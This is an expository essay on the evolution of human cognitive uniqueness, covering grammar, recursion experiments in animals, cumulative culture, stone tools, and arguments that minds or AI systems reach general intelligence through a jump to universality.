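With grammar, each chance to learn a word is for either a noun or a verb, and a speaker needs both to describe an event. The table shows how many people could name a given event if *bq* were 60, every noun-verb pairing were equally common, and grammatical words were no harder to learn.

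| Objects and actions | Words without grammar | Words with grammar | Can name an event without grammar | Can name it with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 93% | 90% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | 58% | 76% |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 20 | 0% | 53% |

With three of each, grammar only breaks even, although it needs a third fewer words. With ten of each, the community without grammar uses each word too seldom to pass it on, and all hundred die out. (In practice people would keep words for the most important events and leave the rest unnamed.)

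For the general condition, suppose there are *n* objects and *n* actions, and that a fraction *p* of the pairings are worth talking about. If most people know most words, the share who can name an event is about 1 − *pn*²/(*bq*) without grammar and 1 − 3*n*/(*bq*ₛ) with it, where *q*ₛ is the chance of remembering a word along with how to use it in a sentence. Grammar does better when

*np* > 3*q*/*q*ₛ

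The left side is the number of events worth mentioning that involve each object. If only 20 of the 100 pairings in the last row were worth mentioning, *np* would be 2 and natural selection would not favour grammar.

This is a real threshold, since the number of useful topics can grow slowly until selection switches from opposing grammar to favouring it. But the threshold is low. Many monkeys know who is related to whom and who dominates whom, as Hauser and colleagues note, so they already have plenty of combinations to think about, yet their calls express very little of this. Defenders of the model can reply that only events worth telling others about count, and that these may be far fewer. The model also has no recursion, since every sentence has exactly one noun and one verb, so it could explain a grammar of that kind but not Merge.

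### Apes that sign

The most direct test of whether an ape can learn grammar is to teach it a language. In the 1970s, a human family raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, and trainers taught him American Sign Language. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* (2024) reports near-unanimous agreement that Nim did not acquire even simple syntax, though researchers still disagree about his vocabulary. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, had hoped Nim would form sentences, but after studying the recordings he concluded that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made, and that his longer strings of signs added little but repetition.

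In 2013 the linguist Charles Yang looked for evidence of a rule in how freely speakers combine words. A speaker who has a rule for joining two classes of word will use "a" and "the" with many of the same nouns, while one who has memorised phrases will tend to stick to the familiar ones. Yang found that young children's combinations were about as varied as a rule would make them, and that Nim's were less varied. This is better evidence than a low count of long sentences, because it compares short phrases with short phrases.

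Apes also have trouble learning words. Chimpanzees can learn several hundred signs with persistent training, while the average high school graduate has learned up to 60,000 words with little effort. Recursion would be of limited use to an animal with so few signs to combine. The difference in vocabulary counts somewhat against the idea that recursion alone separates us from apes.

### Nested sequences in monkeys and crows

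Other experiments have tested for recursion without words. W. Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser played people and tamarin monkeys strings of syllables from two classes, A and B. A correct string had some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, as in AABB. People learned to tell correct strings from incorrect ones and the monkeys didn't, which looked like good evidence of a species difference.

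But no A belonged with any particular B, the way "dog" belongs with "chased". A listener could do well by counting, or by noticing how often the sounds switched between classes. When later experimenters used strings in which particular As and Bs did belong together, people failed to notice wrong pairings. People had probably passed the original test without using recursion, too.

Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, taught participants to touch four brackets on a screen in the right order, first { ( ) } and then { [ ] }. The test put the round and square brackets together for the first time and rewarded any order. Participants could nest one pair inside the other, as in ( [ ] ), or cross the pairs, as in ( [ ) ]. Someone touching brackets at random would nest them 8% of the time. Liao, Brecht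 and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, repeated the test with two carrion crows.

| Group | Nested | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 224 of 240 (93%) | 7% at most |
| Tsimane' adults (Bolivia) | 157 of 251 (63%) | 22% |
| US children aged 3 to 5 | 217 of 500 (43%) | 17% |
| Two crows | 80 of 212 (38%) | 18% |
| Three monkeys, first test | 47 of 180 (26%) | 28% |
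| Three monkeys, after two more lists | 49 of 200 (25%) | 10% |

The Tsimane' adults had no formal training in mathematics or reading, so nesting brackets doesn't require schooling. At first, the monkeys had apparently learned only that opening brackets come early and closing ones late. After more training, two of the three nested the brackets clearly more often than they crossed them (26 times to 9, and 22 to 6), though many other attempts did neither. With completely new brackets, one monkey, Beyoncé, still preferred nesting (34 nested, 16 crossed), while the other two showed no clear preference.

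A simpler strategy could explain most of these results. In training, the closing round bracket always came straight after the opening round one, and the same was true of the square brackets. If an animal picks the opening brackets first and then the usual partner of the last one it touched, only one bracket is left, and picking it completes a nested sequence.

Liao and colleagues therefore tested the crows on three pairs. The crows nested the pairs on 579 of 1,343 trials and hardly ever crossed them. On the harder trials, which combined pairs from the same position in different training lists, they succeeded 31% of the time. Pure guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. A stricter standard is a bird that knows only to touch the three opening brackets first and then guesses, which would succeed 17% of the time. The crows beat both, though on some of these trials the familiar partners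 could still have helped them.

None of the animals were tested on deeper nesting than they had trained on. Liao and colleagues decided against such a test because even children struggle with it. The adults in Ferrigno and colleagues' 2025 experiment did extend both nested and crossed patterns to longer sequences than they had practised. Hauser and colleagues used "recursion" to mean an unlimited rule, so what monkeys and crows have shown falls short of it. But their ability to nest two or three pairs is a good candidate for the kind of intermediate step that supposedly couldn't exist.

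### Combined calls

Wild apes combine calls. Hauser, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *The mystery of language evolution*, denied that animal signals could be precursors of human words, partly on the grounds that animals almost never combine signals to create new meanings. This now looks too strong. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported four types of meaningful call combination in wild bonobos. In three of them, one call modified the other instead of just adding to it. In English, "brown" only adds to "cow", because a brown cow is both brown and a cow, but "fake" modifies "banknote", because a fake banknote isn't a banknote. Another team reported the same year that wild chimpanzees combine calls in several ways that change their meaning.

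These are real combinations, but no one has seen the apes extend them freely. *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* (2023) stresses that people learn arbitrary new words and immediately know where to put them in a sentence, and that researchers have not observed this in other animals. For example, if someone invents the word "blick" for a kind of cup, you can say "my blick is broken". An ape with a small fixed stock of calls could instead memorise every useful pair.

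### Thinking and talking

If Merge did arise in one step, how it helped the first person who had it depends on what language is for. Berwick and Chomsky hold that it first served thought, so that person would have benefited even with nobody to talk to. If its benefit was in communication, a lone mutant would have gained almost nothing, and de Boer and colleagues calculate that the mutation would have been much less likely to spread. The two views also imply different changes in ability. If Merge made new kinds of thought possible, individuals became more general. If language only expressed thoughts that people already had, individuals were already general, and language let them learn more from one another.

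Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson defended the second view in 2024. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, work out causes and effects, and understand what others believe. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when the same people do sums or solve logic puzzles. So an adult can think in sophisticated ways without using the language system.

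One objection is that these patients had decades of language before their strokes, which may have been essential for learning to think as they do. Deaf children whose parents don't sign tend to be late to understand that other people can have false beliefs. A defender of Merge can also say that the scans show the brain areas used to understand sentences, while Merge happens elsewhere in the brain. This is possible, but the scans can't be evidence for or against Merge until someone says where it happens.

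Recursion in thought may also be older than language, or separate from it. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) argue that recursion occurs in vision as well as in language, so it can't have been the only step that gave humans language. Hauser and colleagues themselves suggested that recursion might have evolved for navigation, number or social relationships.

Counting is an example of how language could change what people can think, even if they don't think in language. Animals and people both have a rough sense of quantity, which makes 7 easier to tell from 12 than from 8, and a precise sense that works only up to about 4. Chimpanzees have learned numerals up to 9, but it took thousands of trials, and each numeral took about as long to learn as the one before. Children learn "one", "two" and "three" slowly, but at about three and a half they realise how the whole counting list works, and their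 ability changes abruptly without any change in their genes.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because children usually learn to recite the list of number words before they know what the words mean, and the chimpanzees learned the numerals one at a time. Perhaps a chimpanzee that memorised the list first would have the same insight. But if the list makes the difference, then a piece of language gives each child a new and unlimited ability, which may survive the loss of language later. No child invents the list, though, so somebody has to teach it to them.

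## Cumulative culture

People learn most of what they know how to do from others who already know it, as children learn number words. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, the ecologist Peter Richerson and the psychologist Michael Tomasello argue that the breadth of human ability comes mainly from knowledge that whole populations have built up. If they are right, an individual human mind mainly has to be better than an ape's at learning from others, and need not be much better at solving problems alone.

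*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and techniques that improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Tomasello compared it to a ratchet because each generation keeps what it inherited and adds improvements.

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* gives one of Henrich's arguments. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often couldn't find food, travel or make clothes, even though local people had lived there for thousands of years. Humans spread around the world as one species by using different technology in different places, such as snow houses and kayaks in the north, whereas ants spread by evolving into 14,000 species.

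The explorers' failures show that a human brain alone isn't enough to survive somewhere unfamiliar. But they are weak evidence about how human brains compare with chimpanzees', since a chimpanzee stranded in the Arctic would do no better. Henrich himself thinks human brains tripled in size because people needed to acquire and store so much cultural knowledge. That leaves open how this knowledge began to accumulate, and why it didn't in other apes.

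### Copying a skill accurately

*Transmission fidelity* is the probability *p* that a learner copies a skill correctly. If each person who has the skill teaches it to one successor, it reaches an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people, counting the first. The same formula applies to a chain reaction. Raising fidelity from 90% to 95% doubles the average chain from 10 people to 20.

Fidelity matters even more when there are more learners. If ten people try to learn a skill from whoever has it, the skill is lost only if all ten fail in the same generation.

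| Fidelity | Generations the skill lasts with one learner | With ten learners |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 35 |
| 50% | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 60% | 2.5 | about 9,500 |

These curves are steep but smooth. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) used a simulation to test whether longer-lasting skills could produce a threshold. Each simulated group starts with two of ten basic skills. At each step it invents another basic skill, combines two skills it has, modifies one, or loses one. After 5,000 steps, groups had little culture, and sometimes none, if losses made up more than half of the events. They accumulated a limited amount when losses were exactly half, and had far more skills, and far more complex ones, when losses were 40%. The loss rate alone accounted for 75% of the variation in how cumulative the culture became.

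The position of this threshold is not very surprising, because if every event adds a skill or removes one, the collection grows when additions outnumber losses. It is more interesting that a small change in fidelity could move a group across the threshold. Suppose somebody improves a skill once every 15 generations on average. At 90% fidelity, a chain with one learner breaks about once every 10 generations, so losses make up 60% of events. At 95%, it breaks about once every 20 generations, and losses fall to 43%.

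Nobody knows where apes and people lie on this scale. Lewis and Laland knew of no data on typical copying fidelity in any species, and used the loss rate as a stand-in for it. Their simulation therefore shows what better copying could do, but we need other evidence to establish that our ancestors copied better.

Laland and Seed attribute the fidelity of human cultural transmission to accurate imitation, teaching and language. Children copy even steps that do nothing. When a demonstrator taps a box before raking out a reward, children tap the box too, while chimpanzees go straight for the reward. Skipping the tap is more efficient, but a learner who drops every step that seems pointless will sometimes drop one that matters. For example, few people who cook a poisonous root for hours could explain why a shorter time isn't enough.

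Experiments with chains of people, each learning from the one before, fit this account. Participants pass on designs for objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, the designs are more likely to improve when people can teach or talk. They can also improve when nobody understands why the better ones work, as long as people copy them.

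### Why copying may not pay at first

Accurate copying seems so useful that its rarity needs explaining. In 1996 Boyd and Richerson proposed that it has little benefit while it is rare, because there is nothing difficult to copy until many individuals can copy accurately.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose the brain tissue needed for accurate copying costs its owner 2 units of reproductive success. The first individual to have it lives among others who know only what they could work out alone, so copying them saves a little time, worth 1 unit. The copier is worse off than its neighbours. If everyone could copy accurately, though, skills would pile up until copying was worth 10 units. If the benefit rises evenly with the proportion *x* of accurate copiers, their advantage is

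1 + 9*x* − 2 = 9*x* − 1

which is positive only when *x* is above about 11%. Below that, natural selection removes the ability. Above it, selection spreads the ability to everyone.

A species could therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely, even if its members were almost clever enough for cumulative culture. It might cross the threshold if the same brain tissue first evolved for another purpose, such as working out what rivals intend, or if copying became common by chance in a small, isolated group.

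*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation with a similar result. When social learning was already widespread, large brains and cumulative culture evolved under many conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When nearly everyone started out learning alone, a more plausible starting point, the required fidelity rose to nearly 100%. The designers say they biased the model against social learning, so these figures may be too high. Still, the results suggest that cumulative culture has no single fidelity threshold, because the level required depends on how much the animals already learn from one another.

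### How many people a skill needs

Henrich's own model, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), has a threshold in the number of people. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount *a*, but copies vary, by an amount that depends on *b*, and a few lucky ones turn out better than the original. Those become the models for the next round. The more people try, the better the best copy is likely to be. With *N* learners, the best one is on average *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the typical one, so the average skill changes in each round by

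−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from poor copying, and the second is the gain from choosing among many attempts. The number 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve that Henrich assumed for copying errors. The skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577).

| *a*/*b* | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

The ratio is high when a skill is hard to copy and learners tend to make the same mistakes. Each one-point increase in the ratio multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7.

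Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. Older Tasmanian sites contain bone tools, but these became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools gradually improved. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants and calculated that 800 to 1,000 of them would have been learning a given skill. In the table, that is enough for a skill with a ratio of 7 but not for one with a ratio of 8. A drop in numbers could therefore have made the Tasmanians lose their hardest techniques without harming the simpler ones.

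Other researchers have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, also hunted seals and birds and gathered shellfish, yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

Nobody in this debate thinks Tasmanians had different brains from their neighbours. If Henrich is right, isolation was enough to produce a large difference in technology.

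A group of mostly archaeologists objected in 2016 that such models link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One doubtful assumption is that learners can find and copy the best of all *N* people. Someone who can watch only 30 people learns from the best of those 30, however large the whole population is. Henrich defined *N* as the number of people who interact, but a census doesn't measure that.

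Field evidence for the population hypothesis is mixed. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support it. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population density does. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

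Even if population matters a great deal, it can't fully explain the gap between humans and apes. The model assumes that learners can already recognise the most skilled person and copy a difficult technique, and it doesn't explain how our ancestors acquired those abilities.

### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

If humans differ from apes mainly in social learning, young children should outperform apes on social tasks before they do so on other tasks. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested this on 32 orangutans and on the same 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds whose scores showed no single general factor in a later analysis. The physical tasks involved finding hidden objects, judging quantities and using tools, and the social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding pointing.

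| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Most of the children could copy a solution they had watched, and hardly any of the apes could.

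The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the comparison favoured the children. A human tested everyone, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children also sat with a parent and understood speech. Repeating the tests with a chimpanzee demonstrator might narrow the gap on the social tasks.

A child of two and a half has already had a great deal of talk and attention from adults, so culture could partly explain the toddlers' good social scores. The tie on physical tasks also depends on the children's age, because older children would have beaten the chimpanzees and younger ones would probably have lost. Children may improve later because they have learned so much from others, as Tomasello thinks, or because the human brain matures slowly. A test at one age can't distinguish these explanations.

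Lewis Dean, Laland and colleagues tested for the ratchet directly in 2012. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. The solver first slid a door, then pressed a button to slide it further, then turned a dial to slide it further still. After 30 hours, four of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the second stage and one had reached the third. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, yet in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

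The children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and shared their sticker rewards. The chimpanzees and capuchins treated the box mainly as a way to get food for themselves. Laland and Seed report that individuals did better where there was more imitation, teaching and instruction, both within and between species. That fits the theory, although the correlation might also arise because abler children talk more. The box tested whether one child's discovery helped the others, but it was fairly easy by human standards, and a determined child might have solved all three stages alone.

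### Animals that learn what they do not invent

Apes have traditions. For instance, some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts and others don't. Sceptics argue that each ape reinvents such behaviour, perhaps after noticing where others find food, and that only humans copy techniques they couldn't have invented. Two experiments published in March 2024 count against this view.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a peanut dispenser in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and let the drawer close. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around each machine, none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 others learned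 the skill, and all of them had watched at least nine successful attempts first.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found similar results in an animal with a much smaller brain. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water. Three colonies without a demonstrator never opened a box, though two had 36 hours to try and the third had 72. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps from a demonstrator without receiving that extra reward.

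Bees may not need special understanding to do this. All five learned from demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and learners tended to follow close behind, going through much of the movement themselves.

An animal that fails for months may still be capable of the invention. Bridges and colleagues concede that one bee in a million might solve the box. The chimpanzees may also not have copied the technique itself, since van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open the possibility that they learned only which objects mattered and where to use them. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that, in another experiment, four captive chimpanzees did not learn from demonstrations of how to make and use sharp stone tools.

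Still, bumblebees can apparently learn what they would not have invented, so it is hard to maintain that only humans can. This ability is not enough for cumulative culture, since bumblebees have no known culture in the wild. Most colonies in temperate regions die out each year, leaving young queens that have had little chance to learn from experienced workers. In both experiments, researchers also had to invent the technique and teach it to the animals before it could spread.

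### Whether human culture is unusual because it does not stop

Some animal traditions improve without human help. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. In one experiment, pigeons flew home in pairs, and researchers repeatedly replaced one bird with a newcomer. These pairs found more efficient routes than birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that very simple simulated navigators improve their routes in the same way, so this kind of cumulative improvement doesn't require sophisticated thought.

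Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They argue that animal cultures reach limits and stop developing, whereas human culture can keep developing indefinitely. The pigeons' routes, for example, can't become shorter than a straight line.

It is hard to tell whether a culture has reached its limit or hasn't advanced further yet. Our ancestors made much the same kinds of handaxe for more than a million years. An observer in the middle of that period could reasonably have concluded that their culture had reached its limit.

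Lewis and Laland's simulation suggests one reason some cultures keep growing. The number of skills could grow exponentially when people mostly combined and modified existing ones, but it levelled off when most new skills were invented from scratch. Going from eight tools to sixteen raises the number of possible pairs from 28 to 120, and any pair that works can become part of something else. A stone-tipped spear combines a shaft, a point and glue, each of which has other uses.

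This resembles the way grammar reuses its own output. If people combine tools freely because they can freely imagine new combinations, then open-ended culture depends partly on an ability of individual minds. Morgan and Feldman would then have described the human advantage more accurately, but they would not have shown that it lies in populations rather than individuals.

### Mental abilities as products of culture

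The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture gives people some of their mental mechanisms as well as their knowledge. She uses reading as her model. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a reading instinct, yet practised readers develop a specialised brain area for letters and can't look at a familiar word without reading it. Heyes thinks imitation, understanding other minds and even language develop in a similar way, through children's interactions with adults. For example, babies can't see their own faces, so they may learn to copy expressions from mirrors and from adults who imitate them.

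On this view, human genes did less than most psychologists suppose. They changed us only in degree, by making us more tolerant of one another, drawing babies' attention to faces and voices, and strengthening our general powers of learning and memory.

Teaching seems to support Heyes's view, since societies do it so differently. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that hunter-gatherers often teach by letting children watch, that many herding societies instruct them more explicitly, and that compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. Accumulation can also begin without teaching. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* cites experiments in which people improved on earlier designs after seeing only the finished products. Simple cumulative culture could therefore have come first and made better teaching worthwhile.

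If so, culture can raise its own transmission fidelity. Better teaching preserves more skills, including better ways to teach, so a population slightly above the threshold would move further above it without any genetic change.

Language is a harder case. Deaf children who met at new schools in Nicaragua in the late 1970s and 1980s created their own sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first signers, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse as adults on tests of false belief than younger signers who had more. That supports Heyes on understanding other minds. But the children created a full sign language within a few years, with no adults to learn one from. No group of children has ever invented reading that way. Nim the chimpanzee grew up among people who used signs, yet never acquired even simple syntax. The children therefore brought more to language than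 an interest in faces and a good memory.

### Stone tools and the long delay

Stone tools are the best evidence of when culture began to accumulate, because they survive. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make them, using a sample of 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites (ScienceAlert, *a critical boom in technology*). They compared these with tools made by other primates, the work of inexperienced modern people, and stones flaked at random, all of which took between one and six steps (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024).

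| Period | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, which could be before the Neanderthal and modern human lineages split.

The highest figure in each period depends partly on how many sites archaeologists have found, and a few dozen sequences are a small sample for three million years. The baseline is also imperfect, because modern beginners have larger brains than early toolmakers had and have seen knives. If that is why beginners can manage six steps, earlier hominins may have needed culture even for shorter sequences. The increase from 7 steps to 18 is still probably too large for either problem to account for.

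Toolmaking itself is far older. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge. Hominins apparently kept using simple techniques for a very long time without improving them much. This could be because they copied one another accurately enough to preserve skills but not to accumulate them, or because each group could easily reinvent a simple flake.

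Even handaxes may not have been fully cultural. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that technology changed much faster after handaxes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, which is hard to explain if people learned to make the old and new tools in the same way. Some archaeologists attribute the faster change to a genetic improvement in mental ability around 100,000 years ago. But signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, then vanish and return later, which would not be expected from a genetic improvement.

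A threshold 600,000 years ago would also have come around 23,500 generations before farming, which began about 12,000 years ago. If the number of skills had grown by just 0.1% per generation, it would have increased more than ten-billion-fold before farming began. Growth must have been far slower, or losses must have cancelled most of it. In terms of the chain reaction, *k* would have stayed close to 1 for most of human history, rising above it in some places and falling back in others.

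Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, and cities followed several thousand years later. A new mutation could hardly have spread to all those populations in that time. Richerson, Boyd and the anthropologist Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that people took it up once conditions settled. On that account, hunter-gatherers had the ability to learn farming long before the climate allowed it.

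## The argument that human minds are universal

If hunter-gatherers could have learned to farm long before anyone did, they could presumably have learned algebra too. Some people go further and say that humans could understand anything, given enough time. On this view there was a threshold, and it was as sharp as possible, because a mind either can understand everything that can be understood or it can't. The case for this view rests more on theory from computer science than on experiments with animals.

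### What makes a computer universal

A *finite-state machine*, the simplest kind of computer, has a fixed number of internal states, reads symbols one at a time, and moves between states by fixed rules. Two states are enough to tell whether a row of lamps has an even number lit, since the machine only has to switch state at each lit lamp.

No finite-state machine can check whether brackets match if the nesting can go to any depth. Suppose a machine has five states and reads rows of one to six opening brackets. There are more rows than states, so at least two rows must leave it in the same state. If those are the rows of two and five, a machine that correctly accepts two closing brackets after two opening ones will also wrongly accept two after five. A machine with more states fails in the same way when the nesting is deep enough.

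In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with an unlimited tape that it can read, write on and move along. Such a machine can match brackets, for example, by crossing them off in pairs. Turing also showed that one such machine can imitate any other by reading a description of the other machine from its tape and doing what that machine would do. Computer scientists call this *universality*. Most of them believe that a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, but it can't answer every question. Turing proved that no such machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

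Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking they are finite-state machines. A laptop still counts as universal because you could keep adding storage and it would run ever larger programs without a new kind of processor.

A very simple system can be universal. In Rule 110, for example, a row of black and white cells changes in steps. At each step, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays the same. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the row is long enough and starts with the right pattern. A supercomputer is much faster, but it can't compute anything that Rule 110 couldn't compute eventually.

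### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that jumps to universality have happened several times. One was in writing numbers. A million takes a million tally marks, or a thousand Ms in basic Roman numerals, but only seven digits in modern numerals. With ten digits and a rule about position, people can write any whole number compactly. Another jump was in computing. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to calculate mathematical tables, and then designed the Analytical Engine, which would have been universal. In both cases, people trying to improve a tool for a limited purpose arrived at a universal one.

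Deutsch adds that universal systems have to be digital, because small errors would otherwise build up until a long calculation became useless. A digital circuit can treat a signal of 0.9 as a 1 and restore it to exactly 1 before the next step.

David Deutsch thinks that people made their own jump to universality and became "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it. If we lack something that no tool could supply, part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers that claim no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

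The second half of this reply doesn't work. Trigonometry seems to be beyond chimpanzees, but it isn't supernatural. Another kind of mind could likewise find obvious something that is inexplicable to us. Deutsch can answer that there is only one kind of explainer, so no other mind could have an explanation we couldn't follow, but that assumes what he needed to prove.

The ability to carry out any computation doesn't show that people can understand everything. If an alien understood something we don't, and a computer could simulate its brain, a person with enough paper could work through the simulation by hand. But in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. The person simulating the alien could likewise follow every step without understanding what the alien understands.

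Deutsch distinguishes the two kinds of universality. He holds that ordinary computers are already universal in Turing's sense, but need a further ability, which nobody knew how to program, to create explanations. He expected AI to arrive in a jump too, and thought chatbots could keep getting better at imitating people without coming any closer to AI. His claim about people therefore needs an extra premise, perhaps that a human can grasp any explanation in small steps and then summarise the steps well enough to grasp the whole.

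### General intelligence as all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, defends something like this premise in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, as with Turing's universality, and that a system that has it works differently from one that falls just short.

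The argument starts from how people summarise. A chess player thinks of a long series of moves as one strategy, and an economist thinks of a mass of traders as a market. A summary takes up much less working memory than the details, so people can reason about systems too large to hold in mind. It also follows its own rules. The rules of storytelling, for example, have little to do with those of grammar. Every creature is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to rely on summaries. Ruthenis concludes that the creature must be able to model anything, since it can't know in advance what the next summary will be like.

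That last step doesn't follow. Beavers also live in a world much larger than their heads, and they survive without understanding economics. A creature only has to model the things that affect it, and it can survive even if it models some of those badly.

Ruthenis accepts that a mind could be general and still weak. It might devote little of its brain to general reasoning, use it rarely, direct it poorly, or let instincts override it. The jump in mechanism would then come before any visible jump in ability, which could explain why people with modern-sized brains hunted and gathered for so long before they built cities. This makes the theory compatible with the archaeological record, but it also means the record can provide little evidence for it.

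Ruthenis believed that the language models of 2023 could not form new abstractions outside training. If you told one that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it would answer 2, but only because it already had a pattern with places for a variable's name and value. Ruthenis suggested that the models did everything this way, using a vast stock of patterns that covered nearly every abstraction people had written about. These patterns ranged from solving an equation to pondering the meaning of life as Genghis Khan. Ruthenis also conceded that the theory was hard to test. If a model can play a game you have just invented, the game may just resemble two others it has already learned.

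### Finite memory and time

One objection is that no real mind has unlimited memory or time. Ruthenis and Deutsch both reply that this is only a quantitative limit, which pencil and paper can ease. But they ease it only modestly. A person who completed one step of a calculation every second, day and night for 80 years, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second.

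People can use the laptop. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay that doubts individual humans are generally intelligent, accepts that humans with computers or in organisations come closer, but adds that these combinations have their own blind spots. If a person needs a laptop to be universal in practice, though, much of the credit belongs to the culture that produced the laptop, and the threshold might lie in that culture instead of in the brain.

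Pencils and laptops also can't understand an explanation for us. If an explanation had fifty parts that made sense only when considered together, and nobody could usefully summarise it, a person could write down and check every part and still not see why the explanation was true. We don't know whether such explanations exist. Ruthenis thinks we are fortunate in this respect, because the world has simple regularities at every level. The success of science supports this view, although we would expect scientists to have had the most success in areas where it is true.

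### How low the bar is

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay pointed out that Turing's universality requires very little. If general intelligence requires as little, simple neural networks might have had it by about 1995, and animals long before. Pigeons can memorise hundreds of pictures, so a pigeon could probably learn the eight cases of Rule 110, one for each way of colouring three neighbouring cells, and apply them by pecking at tiles. With an endless row of tiles and no mistakes, the pigeon would be performing universal computation, though it would not understand what it was computing and somebody else would have to lay out the first row.

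Ruthenis replies that Turing's universality is only one of two ingredients, and that the other is a way of planning that can use any model the mind comes up with, however unfamiliar. Someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, would work out that the centre is a good square without having played, and would easily beat a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis thinks animals instead learn what a new fruit is at the same moment as they learn whether it is good to eat, by tasting it.

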